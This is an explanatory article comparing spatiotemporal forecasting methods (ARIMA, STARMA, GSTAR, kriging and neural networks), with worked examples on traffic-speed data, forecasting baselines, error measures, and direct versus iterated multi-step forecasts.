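# Forecasting across space and time: ARIMA, STARMA, GSTAR, kriging and neural networks compared

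## What is being forecast, and what is a baseline for?

Spatiotemporal forecasting predicts the future values of one quantity, typically something like traffic speed, air pollution or influenza cases, at many places at once from past measurements at those places. It differs from forecasting a single series because a measurement at one place can help predict later values at another. For example, a traffic jam at one junction reaches the next junction upstream some minutes later.

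Researchers use four families of methods for this problem. ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) models forecast each place from its own past. Space-time autoregressions such as STARMA and GSTAR add the past of neighbouring places to the same kind of linear equation. Kriging, a method from geostatistics, predicts the quantity at any point in space and time using a model of how the correlation between two measurements falls as they get further apart. Neural networks learn a function from recent measurements to future ones, and some are now pretrained on large collections of unrelated series. Published comparisons rank these families differently, partly because researchers choose different tasks, error measures and simple baseline methods before they fit any model.

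### The table and the forecast

METR-LA, a record of vehicle speeds from 207 detectors on the highways of Los Angeles County, is a good running example. *Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2017) used it to test a neural network for traffic, DCRNN. The record runs from 1 March to 30 June 2012 in five-minute steps. It can be arranged as a table with one row per time step and one column per detector, which gives $N = 207$ columns and $T \approx 35{,}000$ rows (288 steps a day for 122 days). The entry $y_{t,i}$ is the speed at detector $i$ in step $t$.

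The sites are fixed and report at the same times. Other spatiotemporal problems lack this structure. *Machine Learning for Spatiotemporal Sequence Forecasting* (Shi and Yeung, 2018) puts moving points such as pedestrians and dense regular grids such as rainfall maps in separate classes. Traffic detectors and air-quality stations belong to its class of fixed, irregularly spaced sites.

A forecast uses the last $L$ rows, called the input window, to predict a value for row $t+h$, where $h$ is the horizon. In *Spatiotemporal Forecasting*, a university lecture, Hajisafi (2026) defines the traffic task as predicting the next 12 steps from the last 12. With five-minute steps, this means predicting the next hour from the last one. Horizon 3 is fifteen minutes ahead, and horizon 12 is an hour ahead.

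There are two ways to forecast more than one step ahead. An iterated forecast uses a one-step model and feeds each prediction back in as the next input. With five-minute steps, forecasting an hour ahead means running the model twelve times. A direct forecast uses a model fitted to minimize the error at the target horizon. Shi and Yeung judge iterated models easier to train but prone to accumulating error, because they are trained on true past values but have to forecast from predicted ones.

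Researchers then split the table by date. Li and colleagues use 70% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, which on METR-LA puts the splits at about 25 May and 6 June. Researchers fit the model's parameters on the training rows, choose settings such as the length of the input window on the validation rows, and report the error on the test rows. Shuffling the rows before splitting them would invalidate the test, because the speed at 8:05 is nearly the speed at 8:00, and a model trained on 8:00 and 8:10 would only have to interpolate between them. Within the test period, the starting point usually rolls forward, with one forecast from 8:00, another from 8:05 and so on. *Forecast evaluation for data scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) calls this rolling-origin evaluation.

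### Memory, season and neighbours

Autocorrelation, written $\rho(k)$, is the correlation between a series and its own values $k$ steps earlier. Suppose a detector that records speed every five minutes has $\rho(1) = 0.95$, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor at every step. Then $\rho(12) = 0.95^{12} \approx 0.54$, so the current speed still helps predict the speed in an hour, but much less than it helps predict the speed in five minutes.

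Stationarity means that the statistical behaviour of a series does not change over time. In the strict form that Hewamalage and colleagues use, any run of consecutive values has the same joint distribution wherever the run starts. In practice, people use the weaker conditions listed in Imperial College London's *Strict Stationarity*: a constant mean, a constant variance and an autocovariance that does not depend on time. Traffic speed does not meet even these conditions. If a detector averages 65 mph at 3 a.m. and 25 mph at 8 a.m., the mean depends on the time of day. Such a regular cycle is called seasonality, and traffic has at least two, a daily cycle of 288 steps and a weekly cycle of 2,016. A random walk, $y_{t+1} = y_t + \varepsilon_t$ with $\varepsilon_t$ pure noise, is also non-stationary, because its variance keeps growing.

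None of this rules out the statistical methods, because most of them assume only that some transformation can make the series approximately stationary, as Duke University's *Stationarity and differencing* explains. Two such transformations are subtracting the usual speed for that time of the week and taking differences between successive values. Li and colleagues criticise simple time series models because traffic often violates stationarity. Hewamalage and colleagues object to this kind of argument because ARIMA handles non-stationarity only by differencing, which can also be applied before any machine-learning method. Neural forecasters also need a stability assumption. *Graph Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Cini, Marisca and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the rule linking past to future stays fixed while inputs such as the hour of the day vary. A permanent road closure can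 change that rule for all four families of methods.

The spatial weight matrix $W$ is an $N \times N$ table whose entry $W_{ij}$ gives the strength of the tie between sites $i$ and $j$. Li and colleagues compute it from road distance $d_{ij}$:

$$W_{ij} = \exp(-d_{ij}^2/\sigma^2) \ \text{ if } d_{ij} \le \kappa, \ \text{ otherwise } 0,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the distances and $\kappa$ a cut-off. Take three detectors A, B and C along one road, with B 1 km from A and 2 km from C, and let $\sigma = 2$ km and $\kappa = 2.5$ km. The A–B weight is $e^{-0.25} \approx 0.78$, the B–C weight is $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, and A and C, 3 km apart, get zero. Dividing B's two weights by their sum gives 0.68 and 0.32. If traffic moves at 30 mph past A and 60 mph past C, B's neighbourhood average is about 40 mph.

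$W$ is a modelling choice and can be a bad one. Li and colleagues use road distance because two detectors on opposite carriageways can be close together yet record very different speeds. Cini and colleagues build the graph for 485 electricity meters from the similarity between the meters' series.

### Three different tasks

Suppose it is 8:00 and every detector has just reported a speed. Predicting the speed at detector 12 at 8:30 is forecasting at an observed site. Estimating the current speed on a stretch of road with no detector is gap-filling at an unobserved site. Predicting the speed on that same stretch at 8:30 is forecasting at an unobserved site.

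ARIMA, STARMA and GSTAR are models for observed sites. Their equations use the site's own past values, and a stretch of road without a sensor has none. Kriging began as a way to estimate a quantity between measured points. Once its covariance function includes time as well as distance, the same calculation gives forecasts at both observed and unobserved sites.

Neural forecasters mostly target observed sites. Graph neural networks, which combine each site's features with those of its neighbours, are a partial exception because they can work on sites that were absent from training. Cini and colleagues list kriging and "virtual sensing" among the uses of these networks, but warn that accuracy can degrade quickly when a new site behaves unlike the training sites. A detector that started recording an hour ago is an easier case than a stretch of road with no detector, because it has some recent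 readings to use as input.

Comparing ARIMA and kriging at observed sites does not test kriging on the task it was designed for, which is prediction at unobserved sites, and ARIMA cannot be included in a comparison there.

### Floor baselines

Three forecasts require almost no computation. Persistence repeats the last observation, $\hat y_{t+h} = y_t$. Seasonal persistence repeats the last value from the same point in the cycle, $\hat y_{t+h} = y_{t+h-m}$. With a weekly cycle ($m = 2016$), the forecast for Wednesday at 8:00 is the speed at 8:00 the previous Wednesday. The historical average uses the mean of several past cycles; Li and colleagues average over the last four occurrences of the same weekday. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend seasonal persistence as the minimum benchmark for any series with a clear season.

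Which floor is hardest to beat depends on the horizon. For a stationary series with variance $s^2$, always forecasting the mean gives an expected squared error of $s^2$, while persistence gives

$$E(y_{t+h} - y_t)^2 = 2s^2\,(1 - \rho(h)).$$

Persistence is therefore the better of the two exactly when $\rho(h) > 1/2$. For the detector with $\rho(1) = 0.95$, it stops being better between steps 13 and 14, a little over an hour ahead.

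Real results show a similar crossing on PEMS-BAY, a second data set in Li and colleagues' paper, from the San Francisco Bay Area. The historical average uses no recent data, so its mean absolute error is 2.88 mph at every horizon. ARIMA's forecasts depend on the latest readings, and its error rises from 1.62 mph at fifteen minutes to 3.38 mph at an hour.

An error figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. At one hour on METR-LA, DCRNN has a mean absolute error of 3.60 mph, compared with 6.90 for ARIMA and 4.16 for the historical average, which is taken over four past weekdays. DCRNN's error is therefore 48% lower than ARIMA's but only 13% lower than the historical average's. The results don't include persistence, so they don't show whether ARIMA's error of 3.99 mph at fifteen minutes is any better than that of repeating the last reading.

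In theory, persistence is the best possible forecast for a random walk. Hewamalage and colleagues simulated one and ran three machine-learning methods on it. Persistence had a root mean squared error of 0.96, against 0.98 for a neural network, 1.00 for a support vector machine and 1.01 for a random forest. *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple methods, cites a 2014 finding by Morlidge that half of the forecasts across several businesses also did not improve on persistence. Those were business forecasts, not forecasts for sensor networks, but few traffic papers would let a reader check whether theirs do better.

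### Measuring the error

Let $e = y - \hat y$ be the error of one forecast and $n$ the number of forecasts averaged, usually those for all sites and test times at a given horizon.

- MAE, the mean absolute error, is the average size of the miss: $\frac{1}{n}\sum |e|$.
- RMSE, the root mean squared error, squares the misses before averaging, so large ones count for more: $\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum e^2}$.
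- MAPE, the mean absolute percentage error, divides each miss by the true value: $\frac{100}{n}\sum |e/y|$.
- MASE, the mean absolute scaled error, divides the MAE by the average one-step change in the training data: $\text{MAE} \big/ \frac{1}{T_0-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T_0}|y_t - y_{t-1}|$, with $T_0$ training rows.
- CRPS, the continuous ranked probability score, compares a whole predictive distribution $F$ with the value that occurred: $\int \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\right)^2 dx$, where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}$ is 1 when $x \ge y$ and 0 otherwise.

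If the true speeds are 60, 50 and 20 mph and the forecasts are 58, 46 and 32 mph, the absolute errors are 2, 4 and 12 mph. The MAE is 6 mph, the RMSE is 7.4 mph and the MAPE is 24%, most of which comes from the congested 20 mph reading. MAE favors methods that forecast the median, while RMSE favors methods that forecast the mean, so the two can rank methods differently.

MAE and RMSE are in the units of the data, so they can't be used to compare accuracy across data sets. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that an MAE of 10 is good for a series that averages 1,000 and terrible for one that averages 1. Hyndman and Koehler (2006) proposed MASE to fix this in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*. MASE divides a forecast's MAE by the MAE of one-step persistence on the training data. If speeds in the example change by 3 mph per step on average, an MAE of 6 mph becomes a MASE of 2.

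People misread MASE at long horizons because its denominator is always the one-step error of persistence. On a random walk with normal noise, the expected error of persistence grows with the square root of the horizon. At 30 steps it is $\sqrt{30} \approx 5.5$ times the one-step error, so persistence would have a MASE of about 5.5. A model with a MASE of 3 at that horizon has cut the error of persistence by about 45%, even though its MASE is well above 1. Dividing the model's MAE by the MAE of persistence at 30 steps shows whether the model beat persistence at that horizon.

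CRPS is for forecasts that come with a spread. An equivalent formula is $E|X - y| - \frac{1}{2}E|X - X'|$, where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast and $y$ is the true value. If the forecast puts even odds on 40 and 60 mph and the truth is 50, the first term is 10 and the second subtracts 5, for a CRPS of 5. A single-value forecast of 40 has no spread, so its CRPS equals its absolute error, 10. CRPS is a "proper" score, which means forecasters "have an incentive to state their true belief" (*Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, 2017). Lower is better, as with the other four.

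### One model or many

A local model has parameters fitted to one site, so 207 detectors need 207 models. A global model has one set of parameters fitted to all the sites together. Whether a forecast uses the neighbours' data is a separate matter, since a global model can still forecast each site from that site's own past alone.

Pooling the sites gives a global model more data per parameter, so it can be more complex, but a single model can fit poorly when sites differ. Cini and colleagues compared global and local models on simulated data, using recurrent neural networks (which process a series step by step) with no access to neighbours. When every site followed the same rule, the global network had an MAE of 0.400 and the local ones 0.405. When each site had its own coefficients, the global network had an MAE of 0.544 and the local ones 0.461. Giving the global network an embedding, a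 short list of learned numbers specific to each site, lowered its MAE to 0.461.

On METR-LA, the local networks had an MAE of 3.69, the global one 3.54 and the global one with embeddings 3.15. Adding embeddings therefore reduced the global network's error by 11% without any information from neighbouring sites, so when a paper reports a similar gain from a graph, the graph may not be the cause. However, a site with no history has no embedding, so the model with embeddings no longer transfers directly to new sites.

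The four families differ in what they share and in whether they produce a distribution. Graph networks usually produce single values, although Cini and colleagues note that they could produce a spread with a suitable loss function and one extra output per quantile.

| Family | Input | Shared across sites | Predictive distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | One site's own past | Nothing | Yes, usually normal |
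| Space-time autoregression | Past of all sites, plus $W$ in STARMA and GSTAR | All coefficients in STARMA; none in GSTAR or VAR (vector autoregression, a linear model of every site on the past of all sites) | Yes, usually normal |
| Kriging | Measurements with their places and times | The covariance function | Yes, a mean and variance at any place and time |
| Neural networks | Input window from one site or all, often with a graph and the time of day | Most or all parameters; in pretrained models, the same parameters for every data set | Only with a loss function designed for it |

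## How does ARIMA forecast one site at a time?

An ARIMA model predicts the next value at a site from that site's recent values and the model's recent errors. The model has three parts, which give it its name: autoregression (AR), differencing (I, for "integrated") and a moving average (MA).

### The three parts

Autoregression makes the next value a weighted sum of the last $p$ values plus noise:

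$$y_t = c + \phi_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p y_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t.$$

The noise $\varepsilon_t$ has mean zero, constant variance $\sigma^2$ and no correlation with earlier noise.

Differencing replaces the series with its step-to-step changes, $y_t - y_{t-1}$. The model forecasts the changes and adds them to the last observed level. The number of times the series is differenced, $d$, is usually 0 or 1.

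The moving-average part adds weighted copies of the last $q$ noise terms, which the model estimates using its own one-step forecast errors. Suppose the forecast was 60 mph and the detector then reads 50. Persistence would forecast 50 for the next step. A model with one difference and a moving-average weight of −0.6 treats 60% of the 10 mph error as temporary and forecasts 56. Applied repeatedly, this rule makes each forecast a weighted average of all past readings, with weights of 0.4, 0.24, 0.144 and so on, starting from the latest. This method is called simple exponential smoothing, and Hyndman and Khandakar (2008), in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*, point out that every linear exponential smoothing model is a special case of ARIMA.

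The backshift operator $B$ makes the full equation compact. It moves a series back one step, $By_t = y_{t-1}$, so $(1-B)y_t$ is the first difference. An ARIMA($p,d,q$) model is then

$$(1-\phi_1 B - \dots - \phi_p B^p)(1-B)^d y_t = c + (1+\theta_1 B + \dots + \theta_q B^q)\,\varepsilon_t.$$

ARIMA(1,0,0) is a first-order autoregression, or AR(1). ARIMA(0,1,0) with $c=0$ is a random walk, and its forecast is persistence.

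This equation makes three simplifying assumptions. The first is constant variance, represented by the single $\sigma^2$. If speeds at a detector vary more in the rush hour than at 3 a.m., the model's prediction intervals will be too narrow in the rush hour and too wide at night. Transforming the data sometimes helps. Hyndman and Khandakar, for example, take logarithms of monthly visitor numbers to Australia before fitting. The second assumption is linearity, so a 20 mph drop in the latest reading moves the forecast exactly twice as far as a 10 mph drop, even if the larger drop marks the start of a jam and the smaller one is noise. Finally, the equation has no term for any other site, so a jam at the next detector downstream cannot affect the forecast until it reaches this detector.

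### Why long-range forecasts return to the mean

For example, a detector whose speeds average 60 mph and follow an AR(1) with coefficient 0.9 now reads 50 mph, 10 mph below the mean. The forecast deviation shrinks by 10% with each step, so the forecast is 51 mph one step ahead (9 mph below the mean) and 57.2 mph twelve steps ahead ($10 \times 0.9^{12} \approx 2.82$ mph below).

The forecast error consists of the noise that arrives between now and the target time. Noise that arrives early has partly faded by then, by the same factor of 0.9 per step, so the error variance at twelve steps is

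$$\sigma^2\,(1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots + 0.9^{22}) = \sigma^2\,\frac{1-0.9^{24}}{1-0.9^2} \approx 4.84\,\sigma^2.$$

As the horizon grows, this sum approaches $5.26\,\sigma^2$, the variance of the series. This is also the expected squared error of always forecasting the mean. The table compares the three forecasts, with error variances in multiples of $\sigma^2$.

| Steps ahead | Forecast deviation (mph) | Error variance, AR(1) | Error variance, persistence | Error variance, mean |
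|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 5.26 |
| 3 | 7.29 | 2.47 | 2.85 | 5.26 |
| 6 | 5.31 | 3.78 | 4.93 | 5.26 |
| 12 | 2.82 | 4.84 | 7.55 | 5.26 |

The fitted model is barely better than persistence one step ahead and barely better than the mean twelve steps ahead. Even the correct model can't do better at twelve steps, because most of the information in the present values no longer helps predict the future ones. Forecasts from every stationary ARIMA model eventually return to the mean, but the speed varies a lot. With a coefficient of 0.99, 89% of the current deviation from the mean would remain in the forecast after twelve steps.

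A model with $d = 1$ does not revert to a mean. For a random walk, the forecast error variance grows by $\sigma^2$ at every step without limit. The choice of $d$ therefore largely determines how the model behaves at long horizons, and unnecessary differencing can make its forecasts less accurate. Fitting ARIMA(0,1,0) to the detector above would give the persistence forecast, whose error variance at twelve steps is 56% higher than the AR(1)'s.

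### Choosing and fitting the model

The standard procedure comes from George Box and Gwilym Jenkins, who published it in 1970.

1. Make the series stationary, by differencing it or by removing a trend or seasonal pattern.
2. Choose $p$ and $q$ from plots of the autocorrelations. In a pure moving average they drop to zero after lag $q$. In a pure autoregression the partial autocorrelations, which measure the correlation at each lag after allowing for the shorter lags, drop to zero after lag $p$.
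3. Estimate the coefficients, usually by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed data most probable.
4. Check the residuals, which are the one-step errors on the training data. If they are still correlated with each other, the model has missed something predictable, and the analyst goes back to step 2.

The last check needs some judgement on sensor data. The usual 95% band for a residual autocorrelation is about $\pm 2/\sqrt{T_0}$, where $T_0$ is the number of training rows. METR-LA has about 24,000 training rows, which gives a band of ±0.013, so correlations far too small to improve a forecast will still fall outside it.

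Step 2 relies on a person reading plots, which is impractical for hundreds of detectors. Hyndman and Khandakar's algorithm replaces the plots with tests and a score. It first chooses $d$ using the KPSS test, whose null hypothesis is that the series needs no differencing. While the test rejects this hypothesis, the algorithm differences the series and tests again. Most alternative tests have the opposite null hypothesis, so they tend to select too many differences. Hyndman and Khandakar prefer too few, because over-differencing harms forecasts and widens prediction intervals.

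The algorithm chooses the other orders by minimising the Akaike information criterion, $\text{AIC} = -2\log L + 2k$, where $L$ is the maximised likelihood and $k$ is the number of coefficients, including any constant. An extra coefficient lowers the AIC only if it raises the maximised log-likelihood by more than 1. The algorithm can't use the AIC to choose $d$, because differencing changes the data used to compute the likelihood.

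Hyndman and Khandakar count 480 candidate seasonal models even with low limits on the orders, so their algorithm doesn't fit them all. It fits four simple ones, keeps the best and tries up to seventeen variations on it, such as raising or lowering one order by 1 or dropping the constant. Whenever a variation has a lower AIC, the algorithm switches to it and tries variations on that model. It stops when no variation has a lower AIC, so the model it chooses may not be the best of the 480. The newer R package fable also searches stepwise by default, using the AIC corrected for small samples.

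In *A Critical Audit of Spatiotemporal Forecasting Benchmark Datasets and Models*, Martin, Heilig and colleagues (2026) used this kind of search on benchmark data sets, including one with daily page views for 1,068 Wikipedia articles. They required $p+d$ to be no larger than the input window, so that ARIMA would not use older readings than the neural networks did. Models with moving-average terms can still use older readings indirectly, since a past error can depend on readings from before the window.

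### Teaching the model the time of day

A plain ARIMA model does not take the time of day into account. Its coefficients are the same at every hour, and with a window of twelve five-minute steps it uses only the past hour of data. If a detector records the same twelve speeds before the morning rush and after it, the model makes the same forecast both times.

Seasonal ARIMA adds terms at multiples of the season's length $m$, which is 288 for a daily cycle in five-minute data. The seasonal difference $(1-B^{288})y_t$ compares each reading with the one at the same time yesterday. A model with one ordinary difference, one seasonal difference and no other terms forecasts

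$$\hat y_{t+1} = y_t + (y_{t-287} - y_{t-288}).$$

If the speed is 50 mph at 8:00, and yesterday it fell from 45 to 41 between 8:00 and 8:05, the forecast for 8:05 is 46. Yesterday's random fluctuations therefore carry over into today's forecast. Seasonal autoregressive and moving-average terms can dampen them, but the standard equation allows only one seasonal cycle, and traffic has both a daily and a weekly one. Seasonal ARIMA works better with short cycles, such as the $m = 7$ that Martin and colleagues use for the Wikipedia data.

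Fourier terms are an alternative. They describe the usual daily pattern as a sum of smooth waves,

$$s_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[a_k \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi k t}{m}\right) + b_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k t}{m}\right)\right],$$

and leave ARIMA to forecast the deviations from it. With $K = 6$ the daily pattern takes 12 coefficients, whereas a separate mean for every five-minute step would take 288. A second set of waves with $m = 2016$ can represent the week. Annual cycles work the same way, and Martin and colleagues use six Fourier terms for the yearly cycle in weekly chickenpox cases.

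Accounting for the daily pattern can change a forecast considerably. Suppose the detector from the AR(1) example reads 50 mph at 7:00, when its usual speed is 60 mph, and its usual speed at 8:00 is 35 mph because of the rush hour. The plain AR(1) forecasts 57.2 mph for 8:00, because its forecasts return toward a constant mean of 60 mph. If the same coefficient of 0.9 applies to deviations from the daily pattern, the 10 mph shortfall shrinks to 2.8 mph by 8:00, and the forecast is 35 − 2.8 = 32.2 mph.

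Fourier terms assume that the seasonal pattern stays fixed, while seasonal differencing lets it drift. Hyndman and Khandakar's algorithm tests for this drift and takes a seasonal difference only if the pattern changes enough. For traffic, Martin and colleagues tried Fourier terms and, as an alternative, a separate coefficient for each 15-minute slot of the day. The two versions had similar accuracy. On PEMS04, a set of traffic counts from 307 detectors, adding Fourier terms to a plain autoregression reduced its mean absolute error from 27.8 to 22.0.

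### One model iterated, or one model per horizon

The AR(1) example produced its twelve-step forecast by iteration (also called recursion), multiplying by 0.9 twelve times. A direct forecast would instead regress $y_{t+12}$ on $y_t$, and with a long enough record the estimated coefficient would be close to $0.9^{12} \approx 0.28$. *When are Direct Multi-step and Iterative Forecasts Identical?* (McElroy, 2015) proves more generally that the two methods give identical forecasts if they use the same model with the same parameters and an unlimited past. In practice, the forecasts differ mainly because the iterative method fits its parameters to one-step errors, while the direct method fits them to errors at the target horizon.

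Iterated forecasts are more accurate than direct ones when the model is correct, because one-step fitting estimates the parameters more precisely, but a small one-step error can compound if the model is wrong. Suppose the true speed follows an AR(1) with coefficient 0.9, but the detector adds independent measurement noise that accounts for 20% of the variance of its readings. The correlation between readings $k$ steps apart is then $0.8 \times 0.9^k$, so an AR(1) fitted to the readings gets a coefficient of 0.72. Iterating it six times shrinks a 10 mph deviation from the mean to 1.4 mph, while the direct six-step regression forecasts 4.3 mph and has a mean squared error about 9% lower.

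The problem here is more the choice of model than iteration. An AR(1) plus measurement noise is an ARIMA(1,0,1), so adding one moving-average term would fix the iterated forecast. Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, also find in simulations that measurement noise favours direct forecasts, while noise in the process itself favours iteration.

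In the largest comparison on real data, *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006) forecast 170 monthly US economic series from 1959 to 2002. With four lags, the mean squared error of the direct forecasts averaged 0.99 times that of the iterated ones at three months and 1.05 times at 24 months. With twelve lags, the ratios were 1.01 and 1.10. The iterated forecasts were therefore usually a little more accurate, and their advantage grew with the horizon.

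The exceptions were prices, wages and money, for which direct forecasts with four lags had a 13% lower error at twelve months. ARIMA models fitted to several of the price and wage series had large moving-average coefficients, which a short autoregression cannot reproduce, much as in the noisy detector example. The advantage of direct forecasts disappeared with twelve lags.

These results may not carry over to traffic. The economic series had at most 528 observations, so imprecise estimates seriously hurt the direct method. *Variable Selection and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems* likewise finds, from theory and simulations, that iterated forecasts are more accurate in small samples and at long horizons, while direct forecasts can be more accurate if the model misses part of the dynamics. With 24,000 training rows per detector, estimation error matters much less and a wrong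 model matters more.

Martin and colleagues forecast traffic directly at each horizon because they expect a single linear model to do badly over twelve steps. They fit a separate twelve-lag autoregression for each detector and horizon, a total of 2,484 regressions on METR-LA. Because successive readings are so similar, they use ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients and keeps the estimates stable.

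Nonlinear models complicate the choice further. If a one-step model contains the product of the last two readings, iterating it once produces squared and cubic terms that a direct model of the same form lacks. Iteration can therefore make a small model more flexible. Green and colleagues trained very small neural networks to forecast two steps ahead on ETTm1, a record of electricity transformer measurements. The iterated networks had lower test error than the direct ones, but their error varied more between training runs. Ben Taieb and Hyndman (2012), in *Recursive and direct multi-step forecasting*, combine the two methods by starting with iterated forecasts and then fitting a direct correction for their bias at each horizon.

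## How do STARMA and GSTAR bring in neighbouring sites?

ARIMA does not use data from neighbouring sites. Vector autoregression (VAR) does, by predicting each site from the latest values at all sites, but it needs very many coefficients. STARMA and GSTAR are restricted VARs. They use the spatial weight matrix $W$ to combine the values at a site's neighbours into a single average, so all that is left to estimate is how strongly the site responds to that average.

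### What a full VAR costs

Let $y_t$ be the list of values at all $N$ sites in step $t$, each written as a deviation from the site's usual level. A VAR with one lag is

$$y_t = A\,y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $A$ is an $N \times N$ table of coefficients. The entry $A_{ij}$ gives the effect of a deviation at site $j$ on the next value at site $i$. For the 207 detectors of METR-LA, $A$ has $207^2 = 42{,}849$ entries, and each extra lag adds another 42,849.

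On a long record this is less alarming than it sounds. Least squares fits each row of $A$ separately, so what matters is how the 207 coefficients for one detector compare with the number of training rows. As a rule of thumb, which is exact for independent, normally distributed data, fitting $k$ coefficients to $n$ rows multiplies the expected squared error on new data by

$$1 + \frac{k}{n-k-1}.$$

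With METR-LA's 24,000 training rows, estimation error costs a one-lag VAR less than 1%, and a twelve-lag VAR about 12%.

Many spatial records are far shorter. Safikhani, Kamga and colleagues (2017), in *Spatio-temporal modeling of yellow taxi demands in New York City*, forecast taxi demand in 39 zip codes from one day of data, or 96 quarter-hours. Even with 64 of those for training, a one-lag VAR's squared error grows by a factor of 2.6 under the rule of thumb. The VAR's mean squared error on the last third of the day was 1.72. Always forecasting the mean would have given an error of around 1, because each series had a variance of 1 over the whole day. With a second day of data, the VAR's error fell to 0.71.

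### STARMA: the same coefficients at every site

The simplest space-time autoregression, called STAR, needs two coefficients in place of 42,849:

$$y_{t,i} = \phi_{10}\,y_{t-1,i} + \phi_{11}\sum_{j} W_{ij}\,y_{t-1,j} + \varepsilon_{t,i}.$$

The coefficient $\phi_{10}$ multiplies the site's own last value, and $\phi_{11}$ multiplies the average of its neighbours' last values. Each row of $W$ sums to 1, with a zero for the site itself. Graph convolution, the basic operation of many graph neural networks, uses the same kind of neighbourhood average.

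Take three detectors in a line, with speeds that are now 4, 1 and 0 mph above normal. Sites 1 and 3 each have one neighbour, site 2, while site 2 has two neighbours with weights of one half. If the own coefficient is 0.6 and the neighbour coefficient 0.3, the forecasts for the next step are

- site 1: $0.6 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 1 = 2.7$,
- site 2: $0.6 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (4+0)/2 = 1.2$,
- site 3: $0.6 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.3$.

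Iterating the model shows how a deviation spreads.

| Steps ahead | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (now) | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 2.70 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.98 | 1.17 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 0.68 |

Site 1 isn't a neighbour of site 3, so its deviation of 4 mph affects site 3 only from the second step, through site 2. All three forecasts eventually return to zero because the coefficients add up to 0.9. Knight, Leeming and colleagues (2019), in *Generalised Network Autoregressive Processes and the GNAR package*, prove that a model of this kind is stationary if the absolute values of its coefficients sum to less than 1.

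The full model adds more time lags, more distant neighbours and a moving-average part. Immediate neighbours form the first ring around a site, their neighbours form the second, and so on. Each ring $\ell$ has its own weight matrix $W^{(\ell)}$, and $W^{(0)}$ picks out the site itself. The space-time autoregressive moving-average model, STARMA, is

$$y_t = \sum_{k=1}^{p}\sum_{\ell=0}^{\lambda_k}\phi_{k\ell}\,W^{(\ell)}y_{t-k} + \varepsilon_t + \sum_{k=1}^{q}\sum_{\ell=0}^{m_k}\theta_{k\ell}\,W^{(\ell)}\varepsilon_{t-k}.$$

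Here $k$ is the lag in time and $\ell$ the lag in space, while $\lambda_k$ and $m_k$ are the furthest rings used at each time lag. The moving-average terms use the forecast error at one site to adjust the next forecasts at its neighbours. A model with two time lags, the site itself and two rings of neighbours at each lag, and no moving-average terms has six coefficients, whether there are 20 sites or 2,000.

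*Partially Specified Space Time Autoregressive Model with Artificial Neural Network* (Wang and Andrews, 2019) traces these models to Cliff and Ord (1973) and Martin and Oeppen (1975). Pfeifer and Deutsch (1980) then developed a three-stage procedure for fitting them, closely modelled on Box and Jenkins's for ARIMA.

1. Identification: the analyst computes space-time autocorrelations, which measure how strongly values at the sites correlate with the ring-$\ell$ averages $k$ steps earlier, pooled over all sites. The cut-off rules from ARIMA then apply to lags in space as well as in time.
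2. Estimation: without moving-average terms, this is a single least-squares regression on the stacked data from all sites. With them, the fit has to be iterative, because the past noise terms depend on the coefficients.
3. Checking: the residuals should be uncorrelated between neighbours as well as over time. The analyst also looks for coefficients that are indistinguishable from zero.

The plots in the first stage save a lot of computing. Nason, Salnikov and Cortina-Borja (2023), in *New tools for network time series with an application to COVID-19 hospitalisations*, count about 17 million candidate models for monthly data with twelve time lags and four possible ring depths at each lag. Scoring them all with an information criterion would be impractical, so they developed a network version of the autocorrelation plot to narrow the choice.

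### GSTAR: separate coefficients for each site

STARMA assumes that every site responds in the same way to its own past and to its neighbours. A detector just before a busy junction may well recover from a slowdown later than one on an open stretch of road. GSTAR lets the coefficients differ:

$$y_{t,i} = \phi_{10}^{(i)}\,y_{t-1,i} + \phi_{11}^{(i)}\sum_{j} W_{ij}\,y_{t-1,j} + \varepsilon_{t,i}.$$

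For METR-LA this takes $2 \times 207 = 414$ coefficients. If site 1 in the example has a coefficient of 0.8 for itself and 0.1 for its neighbours, its forecast becomes $0.8 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 1 = 3.3$ mph above normal, up from 2.7. The next-step forecasts for sites 2 and 3 stay the same.

To fit the model, the analyst computes each site's neighbourhood average at every step, then regresses the site's next value on its own last value and that average. Borovkova, Lopuhaä and Ruchjana (2008) proved that these least-squares estimates converge to the true coefficients as the record grows, and that their errors become approximately normal, which justifies the usual standard errors. The noise must be unpredictable from the past but need not be normal. However, the result holds for a $W$ fixed in advance. If site 2 really depends three times as much on site 1 as on site 3, GSTAR can adjust how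 much site 2 responds to its neighbours overall, but more data won't correct the equal weights in $W$.

In the taxi study, Safikhani and colleagues used a GSTAR model with one time lag and varied the number of rings, which they defined by counting zip-code boundaries. The table gives mean squared errors on the last third of each record.

| Neighbours in the model | One day of data | Two days of data |
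|---|---|---|
| None | 0.282 | 0.253 |
| 1 ring | 0.271 | 0.227 |
| 2 rings | 0.293 | 0.225 |
| 3 rings | 0.358 | 0.225 |

Including adjoining zip codes reduced the error by 4% with one day of data and by 10% with two. With one day, the error of a model with three rings of neighbours was 27% higher than that of a model with none, even though it had only four coefficients per zip code. Safikhani and colleagues removed most of this increase with a penalty that shrinks the coefficients, especially those on distant rings, which lowered the three-ring error to 0.297. The test sets covered only 32 and 64 quarter-hours, so the 4% gain in particular could easily be specific to that evening.

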